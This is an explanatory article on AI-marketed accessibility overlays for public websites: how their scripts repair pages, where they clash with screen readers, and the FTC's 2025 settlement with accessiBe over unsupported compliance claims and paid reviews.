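# AI accessibility tools on public websites: what they claim and how they affect disabled users

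## What are AI accessibility tools on websites?

AI accessibility tools are scripts that website owners add to their pages to make the pages easier for disabled people to use. On the website of a council, hospital or benefits office, the tool usually appears as a small round button with the figure of a person on it, which stays in a corner of the window as the visitor scrolls. Clicking it opens a panel of settings for text size, spacing and contrast, often with ready-made profiles. Disability World's glossary entry *Accessibility overlay*, for example, mentions a dyslexia-friendly font and a "screen-reader mode". The script may also make changes that aren't visible on the page, such as writing descriptions for images that have none. Vendors are mainly referring to these hidden changes when they speak of artificial intelligence.

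The tools matter most on public websites because people claiming a benefit or booking at the local clinic often have no alternative, whereas a shopper who can't use one shop's website can try another. If a form on a public website fails, a person can lose money or miss treatment.

### Overlays and their two parts

These tools are usually called "overlays". An overlay is a third-party script that changes a website's pages in the visitor's browser, with the aim of making them more accessible. It works only "at the browser level", in the words of the University of Minnesota's *6 Reasons to Avoid Using Web Accessibility Overlays* (2022), and leaves the site's source code as it was, so the old faults return if the owner removes the script. A draft by a W3C Community Group (a discussion group hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards) suggests that the word may come from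 braille overlays, transparent sheets with braille dots that blind people stick over a microwave's flat touchpad without changing the oven itself.

Third-party scripts are common on websites. A W3C community group report (2025) cites a count in which the typical website drew content from more than 20 outside sources, and a tenth of sites from more than 90. A website's owner installs an overlay for all visitors, whereas a browser extension is installed by an individual visitor, who uses it across sites.

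Definitions of "overlay" vary. The 2025 report notes that even the US rulings that used the word did not define it precisely. In *Accessibility Overlays*, a post on the blog of the American vendor AudioEye, Jensen (2026) writes that an overlay "relies solely on automation". This narrower definition would exclude any product that comes with human testers, as AudioEye's does. Under the wider definition, AudioEye's script is still an overlay because it changes the page in the browser.

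Much of the dispute about overlays comes from treating two separate functions as one. The settings panel is visible, and does nothing until a visitor opens it to change text size, colours, spacing or reading aids. Automatic repair looks for accessibility faults and alters the page without the visitor asking, typically while the page loads. Perkins Access' *Do accessibility overlays work?* treats these as two types of overlay, but many products contain both, and Illinois DoIT's *Accessibility Overlays*, the state IT department's advice to its agencies, defines them together. So people who praise overlays and people who complain that one broke a page may be talking about different functions, such as larger text and a faulty repair.

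The main criticism of the settings panel is that it is superfluous. The Overlay Fact Sheet, a critical statement that Rareview republishes, argues that anyone who needs large text or high contrast needs it on every website and in other programs, and so will already have set it up on their computer. AudioEye's *Overlays and Accessibility* replies that the panel serves people who haven't: older visitors, or people with minor or temporary sight problems who don't know their browser's settings. W3C's *Tools and Techniques* gives this some support, acknowledging that some people cannot afford assistive software or don't know it exists. But a panel that helps these visitors on one website may not help them on the next. According to *Option-Driven Design* (2023), overlays neither pick up the device's settings nor share a user's choices between sites, even sites with the same overlay. Perkins Access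 reports that some products do carry settings between sites, and objects to this on privacy grounds, so practice evidently varies.

Automatic repair has to be judged separately, by whether software can find the right faults and correct them. Judging this requires some understanding of how disabled people use a page and what they need from its code.

### How disabled people use the web

Assistive technology is software or equipment that a disabled person uses to operate a computer. Most blind people who use the web rely on a screen reader, a program that turns a page into speech, or into braille on a device with pins that rise and fall. It also lets them jump between headings, links or form fields instead of going through the whole page from the top.

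People with low vision may magnify part of the screen, enlarge the text or change the colours, and some also use a screen reader. People with limited use of their hands may use a keyboard without a mouse, speech recognition, or a switch operated by the head or breath. Many of these devices imitate a keyboard, so a menu that opens only under a mouse pointer excludes the people who use them as well as those who type.

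Deaf people need captions on video. Those whose first language is a sign language may read written text as a second language, and an on-screen interpreter may serve them better. Cognitive and learning disabilities are the most varied group. Some people in this group have text read aloud while they follow it on the page. Pearson's *Understanding Disabilities and Barriers* lists complicated navigation, long sentences and moving content among their barriers.

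These groups overlap. W3C's *Interaction* describes example users such as Marta, a marketing assistant who is deaf and blind, and Elias, a retiree with low vision, a hand tremor and mild short-term memory loss. Elias has no obvious choice among ready-made profiles.

### What a screen reader takes from the code

A screen reader works from a model of the page called the accessibility tree, not from the image on the screen. The browser first turns the page's code into a model of all its elements, then uses that to build the accessibility tree, which it passes to assistive technology through the operating system. MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a reference page for web developers, lists four properties that an object in the tree can have: a name, a description, a role (what kind of thing it is) and a state.

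The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of an ordinary HTML button with the words "Post Comment". The browser records the button's role ("button"), its name ("Post Comment") and that the keyboard can reach it, and the screen reader speaks the name and role. When the user moves to a text field with the Tab key, the browser sends out a signal. A screen reader might then announce the field's name and current text, while a magnifier might zoom in on it, as Chromium's *Accessibility Overview* describes.

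Now suppose the developer builds a search button from a generic box with a magnifying-glass icon and a script that responds to clicks. Sighted mouse users notice no difference. But the accessibility tree contains no role or name for the button, and the Tab key skips it. The New Zealand Government's *Browsers, code and assistive technologies* warns that when such information is missing from the code, some people will not be able to understand or use the element.

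Developers can supply the missing information in code, using alt text and ARIA. Alt text is a written description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of an image. ARIA, which W3C has developed since 2006, is a set of code attributes that identify page elements and their states for assistive technology. With ARIA, a developer can give the generic box the role of a button and the name "Search", or mark a menu as open or closed. ARIA changes only what assistive technology receives, so making the box respond to the Enter key takes further scripting.

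An overlay can add alt text and ARIA to a page after the browser receives it, and the browser then updates the accessibility tree that screen readers use. This lets the overlay repair a page without changes to the site's own code. However, a screen reader announces the overlay's wrong guesses the same way it announces correct labels.

### WCAG and what conformance demands

Website accessibility is measured against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a W3C standard that most accessibility laws refer to. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.0 dates from 2008, version 2.1 from 2018 and version 2.2 from 2023. Each new version keeps nearly all the earlier requirements and adds some. The testable requirements, called success criteria, are divided into three levels. Level A is the minimum, AA includes A and is the usual target, and AAA is the strictest.

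Contrast between text and background shows how the levels work. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1* (2025) defines the contrast ratio as

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white therefore gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21, the highest possible value. Level AA requires at least 4.5 for ordinary text, and AAA requires 7. The grey that designers write as #777777 comes to about 4.48 on white and fails at AA. The next darker grey, #767676, comes to 4.54 and passes, though hardly anybody could tell the two apart.

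A program can do that calculation, but the first success criterion in WCAG is much harder for it. This level A criterion requires images and other non-text content to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". The right alt text for a photograph of a hospital entrance depends on whether the photograph is decoration or is there to show patients which door to use.

The levels also reflect choices that some disabled people would not make. Level A requires captions on recorded video, but only AAA requires sign language interpretation, so a website can meet AA without any signed videos. W3C advises against requiring AAA across whole sites because some content cannot meet every AAA criterion. It also acknowledges that even AAA pages will not be accessible to everyone, particularly people with cognitive, language and learning disabilities.

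Conformance means meeting every success criterion at the stated level, on whole pages and through whole processes. If a benefit claim runs over six pages and the date field on the fifth has no label, the process does not conform, even if the other five pages meet every criterion. *Determine conformance*, from England's Department for Education (DfE), gives a similar example of a page that does not conform because it has an inaccessible chart report embedded in it, even if everything around the report does. By the same logic, an overlay's own button and panel are part of the page and must meet the criteria too.

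One WCAG provision could help overlays meet the standard. A page that fails is still acceptable if visitors can get from it to an equivalent version that conforms, and a note in the standard allows them to reach that version by setting preferences on the page. A settings panel could in principle make a page with weak contrast acceptable this way. But the adjusted page would also have to meet every other criterion at the conformance level being claimed, and the panel itself would have to work with assistive technology.

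### Testing, and the difference between conformance and compliance

An automated test uses only software to check for accessibility faults. It is quick and can cover thousands of pages, but it finds only some kinds of fault. For example, it can detect that an image has alt text but usually not whether the text is right. In a manual test, a person checks the site, usually with a keyboard and a screen reader. A draft evaluation method from W3C (2026) states that "most accessibility checks are not fully automatable". NHS Digital's *Accessibility checklist and guidance* lists the order of content in the code as something to check by hand, with some support from tools. This order determines the order in which a screen reader reads the content.

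Public bodies therefore combine automated and manual tests. The British government's guide *Understanding WCAG 2.2* tells service teams to use both and to get an accessibility audit. Passing an automated test is thus weak evidence of conformance. This matters particularly for overlays, because if software can't recognise a fault, an automated test will miss it and an overlay probably won't repair it.

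Compliance means meeting a legal duty, which varies by country. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG)* gives level AA as the legal requirement for websites. Public bodies must also publish an accessibility statement that reports how far they conform. A public body's website could therefore conform to WCAG but still break the law if it had no statement.

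### From read-aloud toolbars to products sold as AI

Website add-ons of this sort predate the current interest in AI. The Overlay Fact Sheet traces them to the late 1990s, when ReadSpeaker and Browsealoud added text-to-speech to websites. Later products added controls for font size and colour. In 2014, the makers of a well-known screen magnifier launched Sitecues, which added zoom and speech to the websites of American universities, libraries and some government bodies. It is no longer on the market.

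Automatic repair has separate origins in university research, where it began with users. *CodeA11y* (2025) describes how researchers built shared collections of scripts and metadata, including AccessMonkey and Accessibility Commons, so that people who ran into a fault could help correct it for others. Another script enlarged each page as much as possible without making the content overlap. Commercial overlays adopted the technique of changing a page after delivery, but their vendors sell them to website owners rather than to the people who need the repairs.

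Five vendors come up most often:

- accessiBe, which three founders started in 2018 and which has raised $58 million. Its main product, accessWidget, scans a site and tries to repair it in real time.
- UserWay, which Allon Mason founded in 2016. It went public in Tel Aviv in 2022 and has belonged to Level Access, another accessibility company, since 2024.
- AudioEye, which sells automatic repair together with work by human experts.
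- EqualWeb, an Israeli company whose product likewise combines a panel with automatic repair.
- Recite Me, a British company whose toolbar mainly reads text aloud, restyles it and translates it.

The Overlay Fact Sheet names the first four among its examples but not Recite Me, whose toolbar is closer to the read-aloud products of the 1990s. It also warns that some overlays are distributed under other companies' names, so the brand on the button doesn't always show whose software is running.

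## How do the tools work, and which parts use AI?

Overlays from different companies work in much the same way, starting with a line of code that the website's owner adds. *Modular systems and methods for selectively enabling cloud-based assistive technologies* (Bradley, Baker and colleagues, 2020), a patent owned by AudioEye, describes the process step by step. The patent sets out a design and continues a 2016 application, so AudioEye's current product may differ. accessiBe gives less technical detail, mostly in its marketing.

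A hospital's booking page can serve as an example. It has four faults:

- The instructions are in light grey text (#999999) on a white background.
- The field for the appointment date has no label in the code.
- A photograph of the hospital entrance has no alt text.
- A leaflet about preparing for the appointment is a PDF file without tags, the hidden marks that tell a screen reader what is a heading and what to read first.

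### Loading the script and finding faults

The line of code usually goes in a part of the site that all pages share, such as the footer. When a patient opens the booking page, the script sends the page's address to the vendor's server. The server looks up any repairs it has stored for that page and returns them for the browser to run, and none of these steps needs AI.

Some of the stored repairs are handmade. AudioEye's script is designed to apply these first and then look for further faults. If an employee has already written a label for the date field, the patient's screen reader announces it, and the patient can't tell that a person wrote it. Jensen (2026) writes in *How AudioEye's Accessibility Technology Actually Works (And Why the Difference Matters)* that the company still delivers its experts' repairs through the same script. So if a site works well with AudioEye installed, that may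 be due more to the staff than to the software.

The script then reads the DOM (document object model), the browser's model of all the elements on the page. It checks them against a list of known faults, such as an image without alt text, and runs a ready-made repair for each one it recognises. AudioEye (2022) describes these repairs as "if X, then Y" rules, and the company had more than 70 of them at the time. For example, if a level 4 heading comes straight after a level 2 heading, the script changes the levels to close the gap.

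Developers write such rules in advance. Machine learning can help them write more, and another AudioEye patent describes a system that suggests new repairs based on past ones.

### Guessing what each element is

Rules like these work when the fault is obvious from the code. But if a developer built the booking page's "Next" button from a generic box, its code looks like that of any other box. The script has to infer from the box's appearance or behaviour that it is a button.

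accessiBe says it uses AI to identify the elements of a page. Its *Advancing web accessibility with AI* describes an engine that examines elements with computer vision and compares them with millions of earlier ones to recognise a menu or a form by its layout. In December 2024 accessiBe announced a new engine that would use machine learning to classify headers, menus and buttons, and would also include dozens of new rules. Presumably the trained model classifies each element, and a fixed rule then adds the ARIA attributes that kind of element needs.

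The W3C community group's 2025 report states that automation today relies on rules and algorithms that people write, "rather than AI and Machine Learning". This is hard to reconcile with accessiBe's account, which gives AI a much larger role, though the report assesses techniques in general and doesn't examine any vendor's engine. accessiBe's page doesn't settle the matter either, because the text under its heading on image recognition is about testing by people.

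None of these accounts mentions a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. AudioEye's patent comes closest, with a "natural language engine" that turns image recognition results into a readable phrase.

Guessing is also easier when a page's code is clean. *Overlays Underwhelm at ID24*, a 2022 talk by Roselli, an accessibility specialist who opposes overlays, reproduces accessiBe's terms of service from December 2020. They required the customer's source code to follow W3C's standard "without any errors or validation warning". Few sites that needed an overlay would have met that condition.

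### Repairing the four faults

The grey text needs no guessing, because the WCAG contrast formula, (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), needs only the luminance of the two colours. For white this is 1. In #999999, the red, green and blue values are each 153 out of 255, or 0.6, which WCAG's conversion turns into a luminance of

((0.6 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.319

The contrast ratio is therefore

(1 + 0.05) / (0.319 + 0.05) ≈ 2.85

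and the text fails, since level AA requires 4.5. The script can also run the formula backwards. To reach 4.5 on white, the text can have a luminance of at most 1.05 / 4.5 − 0.05, or about 0.183. The lightest grey within that limit is #767676, so the script can swap one colour for the other by arithmetic alone.

The contrast formula needs a single background colour, but text on real pages may lie over a photograph, a gradient or an animation, as the accessibility consultant Karl Groves pointed out in *Automated Lies, with one line of code* (about 2018).

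Even on the plain white booking page, the text may stay grey until the patient opens a settings panel and asks for more contrast, although this is the easiest of the four repairs to compute. The *Complaint* against accessiBe from the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, quotes a company video in which colour contrast is handled through the settings panel. AudioEye describes its automatic repairs as invisible to people who don't use assistive technology, which seems to rule out changing the colour of the text.

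For the date field, the script has to identify which words on the page are its label. Bradley and colleagues look for likely words in nearby text, such as "first" and "name", and at the position and type of the elements. This will often work, but a form might have two labels side by side, "Appointment date" and "Date of birth", with their two fields in a row underneath. If both labels come before both fields in the code, the last words before the appointment field are "Date of birth". A rule based on code order would give the field that name, and a blind patient would enter their date of birth there. Using position on the screen instead would get this form right, but might fail on a different layout.

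Describing the photograph requires image recognition. In AudioEye's design, the script sends the picture to a recognition server and inserts the description that comes back. The patent's examples are "president Obama" and "George Clooney", and for a famous face, the name may well be all that a reader needs. For the hospital entrance, the server might return "brick building with glass doors", which could be accurate but useless to a patient who needs to know that it is the step-free entrance on the east side. According to a product document from accessiBe, its software also extracts text from images, which would help if the photograph showed a sign. If the photograph is only decoration, its alt text should be empty so that the screen reader skips it.

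Groves argued that AI might identify what an image contains but not what it was meant to represent. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2018, and W3C's report accepts that AI is becoming good at describing still pictures, but the argument about purpose holds up better. A heading such as "How to find us" above the photograph would be a strong clue, but only the hospital knows why it put the picture there. AI also makes recognition errors. On one website running accessiBe's accessWidget, the FTC found a picture of steak with the alt text "Brown bread on white ceramic plate".

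W3C's report rates each kind of repair by how far software can automate it. The ratings seem to reflect how easily software can add something to a page, more than how often the addition is right. The report rates alt text and form labels as automatable "in many cases", but warns that an automatic label may not reflect what the field is for. It rates colour contrast as automatable only "in some cases", because a designer may want to reconcile the new colour with the organisation's branding. In tests by Hartman and Gorichanaz, in *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, alt text and form fields were also the overlays' most successful repairs, though with serious drawbacks.

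The overlay's script can't repair the leaflet, because the page contains only a link to it. The link opens a separate file with its own internal structure, and the script does not run there. Someone has to edit the file or publish the same text as a web page, though W3C's report suggests that a script could at least warn people before they open an inaccessible PDF. According to the FTC, accessWidget doesn't cover PDFs unless the customer buys additional services.

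The same limit applies to booking if the hospital uses an outside company's system at another web address. The overlay won't work there unless that company has installed it too. The FTC says visitors may have been unable to complete purchases and reservations for this reason.

### Keyboard changes and repeat scans

A correct label would not make the date field work from the keyboard. Many forms ask for a date through a pop-up calendar, and the FTC found a reservation form in which keyboard users could not move from one month to the next. To fix that, a script would have to change how the calendar responds to each key without breaking the site's existing calendar code.

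accessiBe assigns keyboard navigation to its AI process. W3C's report gives keyboard access its lowest rating, automatable "in no significant way", and says the same of rebuilding faulty interactive components. This is fairly strong evidence, because the group is hardly hostile to overlays. It started out as the Overlay Community Group before it changed its name, and Roselli calls it a smoke screen for them.

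Overlays do make smaller keyboard changes using fixed rules. AudioEye's design includes a menu that lets keyboard users jump to any heading, link or image on the page. The Tab key normally skips headings, so the script makes the chosen heading reachable and undoes the change when the user moves on.

The process has to repeat because pages change. When the patient picks a clinic, the booking page may load a list of available appointments, and these new elements have none of the earlier repairs. The hospital may also replace the photograph. Bradley and colleagues propose checking periodically that a repaired image is still there, and prompting for a new description if it has changed. accessiBe advertised a new scan every 24 hours. With a daily scan, a photograph added in the morning could go without a description for the rest of the day.

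### How added code clashes with a screen reader

Most of these changes are meant for people who already use a screen reader. If the overlay makes an incorrect inference or attempts to perform the screen reader's functions, the two can interfere with each other.

The simplest case is a wrong role or state. The FTC describes a five-star rating that a screen reader announced as a "previous" button. On a restaurant's site, the screen reader announced the dessert tab as selected while the page showed appetisers. States change more often than roles, so a script has to keep updating them. If the script marked "Morning" as selected on the booking page and missed the patient's switch to "Afternoon", the patient could book the wrong time.

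The FTC's examples come from sites that were running accessWidget, and the complaint doesn't separate the faults the overlay added from those it failed to repair. Some of the alt text on the FTC's list is just a file name. accessiBe says it leaves a site's existing alt text alone, so these may have been the site owners' mistakes.

Automated fixes can also get headings wrong. Suppose the booking page has the line "No appointments on bank holidays" in large bold type. A script that classifies text by its appearance might turn it into a heading, and a patient who jumped there would find no section underneath. AudioEye's rule for closing gaps in heading levels can make a subsection look like a separate section if the level 4 heading was right and the developer had forgotten to code the level 3 heading above it.

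An overlay's keyboard shortcuts can also conflict with existing ones. Screen readers depend on keyboard commands. In NVDA and JAWS, two common screen readers for Windows, pressing H moves to the next heading. Bradley and colleagues suggest the space bar for showing the overlay's icon, Escape for stopping its tools and, as one option, Ctrl+R for opening the menu of page elements. But the space bar already presses a button or scrolls the page, Escape closes a dialog, and Ctrl+R reloads the page in most browsers. If the overlay receives the key first, the usual action may not happen. A patient who presses Ctrl+R for the menu could also lose a half-completed form if the browser receives the key first and reloads the page.

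The overlay may also speak. AudioEye's design includes an audio player for people without a screen reader, but a screen reader user who starts it will hear two voices at once. The inventors seem to have foreseen this, since a separate key combination opens the toolbar with the player silent. They also propose playing a distinctive tone on the first visit or on every visit, as branding. Roselli demonstrates a worse case on the website of the overlay vendor AccessUS, where speech starts automatically and the page shows no control for stopping it.

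In lawsuits that Roselli collected, blind plaintiffs say that when they switched an overlay on, a panel opened without their screen readers announcing it, so they stayed on the page underneath and could not use the panel. accessiBe plays screen reader users an announcement inviting them to turn its adjustments on, so this part of the repair isn't wholly automatic. In another lawsuit, quoted in Roselli's *#accessiBe Will Get You Sued* (2020), the plaintiff says that accepting such an invitation made parts of a shop's website harder to reach. These are the plaintiffs' allegations, not court findings.

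A tool can avoid such clashes by leaving the page unchanged. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents an assistant that does this while giving screen reader users step-by-step guidance.

### The settings panel and the computer's own settings

The settings panel mostly works by fixed rules. When a visitor chooses larger text or wider spacing, the script changes the page's styling. A ready-made profile makes several such changes at once. Ekerling (2024) patented a version for accessiBe in *Using a web accessibility profile to introduce bundle display changes*. Vendors sometimes contradict themselves about whether they sell a panel. Jensen says that AudioEye has no toolbar, but AudioEye's WordPress plugin page lists a "Usability toolbar" in all its base plans.

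*The overlay personalization farce*, by Groves, is the most thorough comparison of these panels with the settings people already have. It covers the main vendors' panels, Windows, macOS and the common browsers, but the research is now some years old, as it ran from October 2021 to January 2022. Groves sells accessibility services and therefore competes with the vendors. The article doesn't name them because some of them take legal action against critics, so readers can't check the findings product by product.

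| Setting | Overlay panels, 2021–22 | Browser or operating system, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Text size | Only one went above 200%, often with overlapping text | Much larger zoom, often without such problems |
| High contrast | In all panels, with uneven results | More options and finer control |
| Stopping animation | In all panels, but effective in only three | Available |
| Mouse pointer | Large black or large white only | Many colours and sizes |
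| Voice control | In one panel, only in Chrome and unreliable | Available and far more capable |
| Line height | In four panels, mostly good | Not available |
| Letter spacing | In four panels, separately adjustable in two | Not available |
| Dimming the page around the text being read | In four panels, but only with a mouse | Not available |

On this evidence, the panels were mostly poor copies of existing settings, though they had a real advantage in text spacing. Groves thought line height was probably their most useful feature, but added that browser extensions could adjust it on every site. Three panels also had a keyboard navigation feature, and in all three it disrupted the behavior keyboard users expect. Groves is inconsistent about fonts, writing in the article's summary that people can change them in the browser and operating system, but in the detailed findings that they can't.

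The panels may have improved since then, and computers' built-in settings have certainly changed too. W3C's 2025 report says that people may be able to set text spacing in the operating system, for programs that respect the setting, which would reduce the panels' main advantage. Roselli names Edge's Immersive Reader as a built-in counterpart to the older read-aloud overlays. But W3C's report also points out that menus move when the operating system changes, and that people who adjusted a setting once soon forget where it was. A button on the page is easier to find, but it adds another place where the same setting might be on or off.

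A panel's settings may not follow the visitor to other sites. AudioEye's patent describes a way around this, in which an invisible frame on each customer's site stores the visitor's choices in a cookie that other sites with the same overlay can read. This works only if the browser accepts third-party cookies, which many people block to avoid tracking. Roselli shows that when a visitor had blocked them, one shop's website displayed a message saying that the browser's privacy settings were preventing the accessibility mode from staying on, and asked the visitor to allow third-party cookies.

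## What do the vendors promise, and what did the US regulator find?

Vendors promise the organisations that buy overlays that their websites will conform to WCAG, that the sites will keep conforming as their content changes, that the owners will be safe from lawsuits, and that disabled visitors will benefit. accessiBe's promises are unusually well documented because the FTC and some of the company's own customers both collected its advertisements. AudioEye describes its product as a mixture of software and repairs by experts, so the FTC's allegations about accessiBe can't be assumed to apply to other vendors.

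### The four promises, then and now

accessiBe's boldest promise was conformance from one line of code. Once the customer had pasted it in, according to a demonstration video that the FTC quotes, the settings panel covered about 30% of WCAG's requirements at once. AI then started on the other 70%, and finished within 48 hours. The company repeated the 30/70 split on Instagram in September 2021. A shorter video offered every business compliance with both WCAG and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, for $490 a year.

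The percentages are hard to match to the standard. WCAG 2.1 has 50 success criteria at levels A and AA, so 30% would be 15. The video credited the panel with fonts, text size, spacing, contrast and cursors. However, fewer than ten of the 50 criteria deal with the size, spacing, colour or movement of on-screen content, and none requires a choice of fonts or cursors. The remaining 70% included screen reader and keyboard repairs, which the video said usually involve manual work. Tribeca Skin Center, a dermatology practice that had bought the product, used the same percentages in its *Class Action Complaint* (2024) to argue the opposite, that even the best software can detect only 30% of WCAG's guidelines and people have to check the rest.

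A website can stop meeting accessibility standards whenever somebody publishes a new page. accessiBe said its daily scan would find and repair faults in new content. In an August 2022 welcome email, it also promised new customers monthly "compliance audits".

Vendors aimed their promises about lawsuits at American businesses, which often face legal claims over inaccessible websites. Tribeca Skin Center reproduces a Google advertisement from January 2020 with the words "Avoid Lawsuits with Accessibe". In June 2024, accessiBe still told customers on its support pages that its documents should be enough to "stop any lawsuit in its tracks". In case they weren't, it also offered a "Litigation Support Package" of test results and suggested responses.

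Of the four promised benefits, the one to disabled people was the vaguest. A LinkedIn post advertised accessWidget to online shops as a way to let disabled people buy their products "like everyone else". None of the advertisements in the FTC's complaint includes a figure for this, such as how many more blind visitors completed a purchase.

accessiBe has since softened some of its wording. The current phrases in the table come from accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement*, a page that displays award badges for winter 2026.

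| Promise | Earlier wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | "Automatically comply with the WCAG 2.1 at the AA level" (Facebook, March 2020) | "supporting ADA compliance and WCAG conformance" |
| Continuing conformance | "Automatic, 24/7 accessibility compliance" (email, August 2022) | "scans, remediates, and monitors your website daily" |
| Protection from lawsuits | "Absolutely!", in answer to whether accessiBe protects customers from lawsuits (website, February 2021) | "no customer has ever lost a court case" |
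| Benefit to users | "make the internet accessible by 2025" (email, August 2022) | "Built with the disability community" |

The first row shows the largest change. The company used to say that accessWidget delivers conformance, and now says that it supports conformance. The company also sells manual audits, custom repairs and tests with disabled people, which it describes as services that "go where automation can't". In 2020 it paid for a review that praised its product for working without any human intervention.

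accessiBe's lawyers had been more careful than its advertisers all along. The terms of service that Tribeca Skin Center quotes offer software to "assist you in promoting the accessibility" of a website in accordance with WCAG. But the same terms also state that installing accessWidget enables the "automatic addressing and resolution" of accessibility issues, so a customer who read the contract would still have come away with high hopes.

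### The FTC's case against accessiBe

The FTC told accessiBe in November 2022 that it was investigating the company. In January 2025 it announced a proposed complaint and settlement, which it said the commissioners had approved 5–0. After 30 days of public comment, the FTC voted 3–0 to make the settlement final, and issued the order on 21 April 2025. This kind of settlement, called a consent order, is binding on the company but isn't a court's finding, because no judge heard the evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

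The FTC made three charges against accessiBe. Two concern paid reviews, and the other is that the company had no adequate basis for claiming that its AI "makes any website compliant" with WCAG and keeps it compliant. A few failures are enough to disprove a claim about every website, and the FTC mostly reports failures "in a number of instances", without saying how many websites it tested or how it chose them. The complaint is therefore good evidence against the slogan, but it can't be used to estimate how often accessWidget fails.

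The FTC relied on manual tests of websites in banking, medicine, property, restaurants and several other fields. On some gallery pages, which consisted almost entirely of pictures, no image had alt text. An e-book seller's "featured book" images were coded as hidden, so blind visitors could not know they were there. Elsewhere, a picture of lemon chicken with asparagus on a white plate had the alt text "cooked food on green ceramic plate".

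Screen readers announced the wrong state, open or closed, for some menu buttons and no state for others. The testers also found incorrect headings. Some tables had faulty code for the row and column headers, so a screen reader read out the cells without their headers. A blind patient using a clinic timetable with this fault would hear "9.30" but not which day it was for.

People using a keyboard could enter one search box but not leave it. On other sites they couldn't choose the length of a mortgage or move a price-range slider, and sometimes nothing on the screen showed which element they had reached. Screen readers didn't always announce that an item was added to the shopping basket or that a form still had a required field. The FTC classes all these faults as failures at level A or AA, so any one of them would stop a website conforming at the level accessiBe advertised.

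The FTC's most damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own testers manually checked websites running accessWidget and found errors on nearly all of them. The errors affected navigation, menus, carousels, tables, labels, roles and alt text. The FTC doesn't give the number of sites, the dates or the severity of the errors, so some may have been trivial. But even trivial errors can break a promise to make any website fully conformant. If the allegation is accurate, the company at some point had its own evidence that the promise was false.

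The FTC also objected to how accessiBe disclosed what its product didn't cover. Besides PDFs and outside domains, the exceptions included audio, video and embedded content, unless the customer bought extra services. accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in its terms of service, in blog posts or on minor pages of its website. A hospital that publishes most of its patient leaflets as PDFs could easily have missed that they weren't covered.

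### Reviews that accessiBe paid for

Buyers may have mistaken some of accessiBe's advertising for independent opinion. In September 2020 the web design site Webdesigner Depot told readers in a long review that after the first 48 hours, "your website is compliant". According to the FTC, accessiBe had paid $1,900 for the review and approved it before publication. Webdesigner Depot also had accessWidget on four of its websites, in exchange for more advertising. accessiBe then promoted the review on Facebook and Twitter.

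Webdesigner Depot did not at first disclose this relationship in the review. After readers posted negative comments, it added a line in small print at the end describing accessiBe as its "web accessibility partner". In December 2020 it told accessiBe that it could no longer leave out the word "sponsored". Another site, UX Planet, received $850 for an article on making a website ADA compliant with accessiBe.

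The FTC alleges that this was part of a campaign in which accessiBe hired a marketing company to produce numerous similar reviews and manipulate Google's results so that criticism from users appeared lower down. In some cases accessiBe, or people acting for it, asked publishers to remove the disclosure that it had paid. Employees or others had warned the company that this was deceptive. It dropped some of its advertising agencies after a review in June 2022, but didn't start checking the published articles until April 2023. Many were still online when the FTC issued its complaint.

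This charge depends much less on technical judgement than the WCAG charge, since it concerns whether accessiBe paid for reviews. It also affects how much weight to give the favourable reviews from those years, because readers often couldn't tell which ones accessiBe had bought.

### What the order forbids and what it leaves open

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars accessiBe from claiming that an automated product can make any website WCAG compliant, or keep it compliant, unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The same standard applies to any other claim about how well such a product works.

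The order also prohibits accessiBe from falsely presenting reviews as independent and requires it to disclose its connections with people who endorse its products. The company must tell customers before they pay that the product won't repair outside domains or subdomains that don't use it. The order lasts for at least 20 years, and each later violation could cost accessiBe up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

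accessiBe also had to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. That equals about 2,040 annual subscriptions at the standard price of $490. accessiBe's home page once claimed the trust of 167,743 businesses, and shared equally among them the money would come to about $6 each.

The company may still sell accessWidget, and it could return to its old slogan if tests supported it. Its current page doesn't use the slogan, which might be because of the threat of penalties or a lack of evidence. The order's specific ban on compliance claims covers WCAG, not the ADA. Claims about the ADA fall under the order's general rules, which cover any statement about performance and any material misrepresentation. The order doesn't bind other vendors.

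Two of the five commissioners limited the scope of their votes. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, Ferguson supported the performance charge because accessiBe had misrepresented what its product could do on the customer's own domain. The two commissioners took no position on whether the ADA or WCAG makes a website's owner responsible for outside domains, such as a booking system that another company runs. The case therefore leaves open who must make such a system accessible.

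The FTC (2025) defended the settlement in letters to people who had commented on it. Many critics supported the case but doubted that $1 million would deter anyone. The FTC replied that the order offered "comprehensive relief overall", and it made no changes. Roselli had asked the FTC to make accessiBe state in its marketing that accessWidget does not make sites compliant and may introduce new legal risks. The FTC declined, saying the ban already matched the advertising claims it had challenged. Groves wanted the FTC to consider action against other overlay companies. It answered only that the order would "send an important message to the industry".

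### accessiBe's reply

accessiBe's founder, Dekel Skoop, says the company disagrees with the allegations and settled so that it could concentrate on its products. accessiBe makes three main objections: that the claims were largely based on outdated information from 2019 to 2022, that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors, and that the FTC may have used flawed testing methods.

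The objection is right about the dates of the advertisements, since those dated in the FTC's complaint run from March 2020 to October 2022. But the FTC was judging whether accessiBe had evidence for its claims when it made them, and later improvements to the product can't supply that evidence. The old promise about stopping lawsuits was also still on accessiBe's website in 2024, when Tribeca Skin Center found it there. The objection has more force on the question of how well accessWidget works today, because the FTC doesn't date its tests and its complaint doesn't cover the product after April 2025.

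Failing to reproduce an error is limited evidence that it never existed, because websites change and the fault could have disappeared after the FTC's tests. accessiBe also writes that it couldn't reproduce "many" of the errors, which suggests that it could reproduce some. It doesn't name the errors or the experts.

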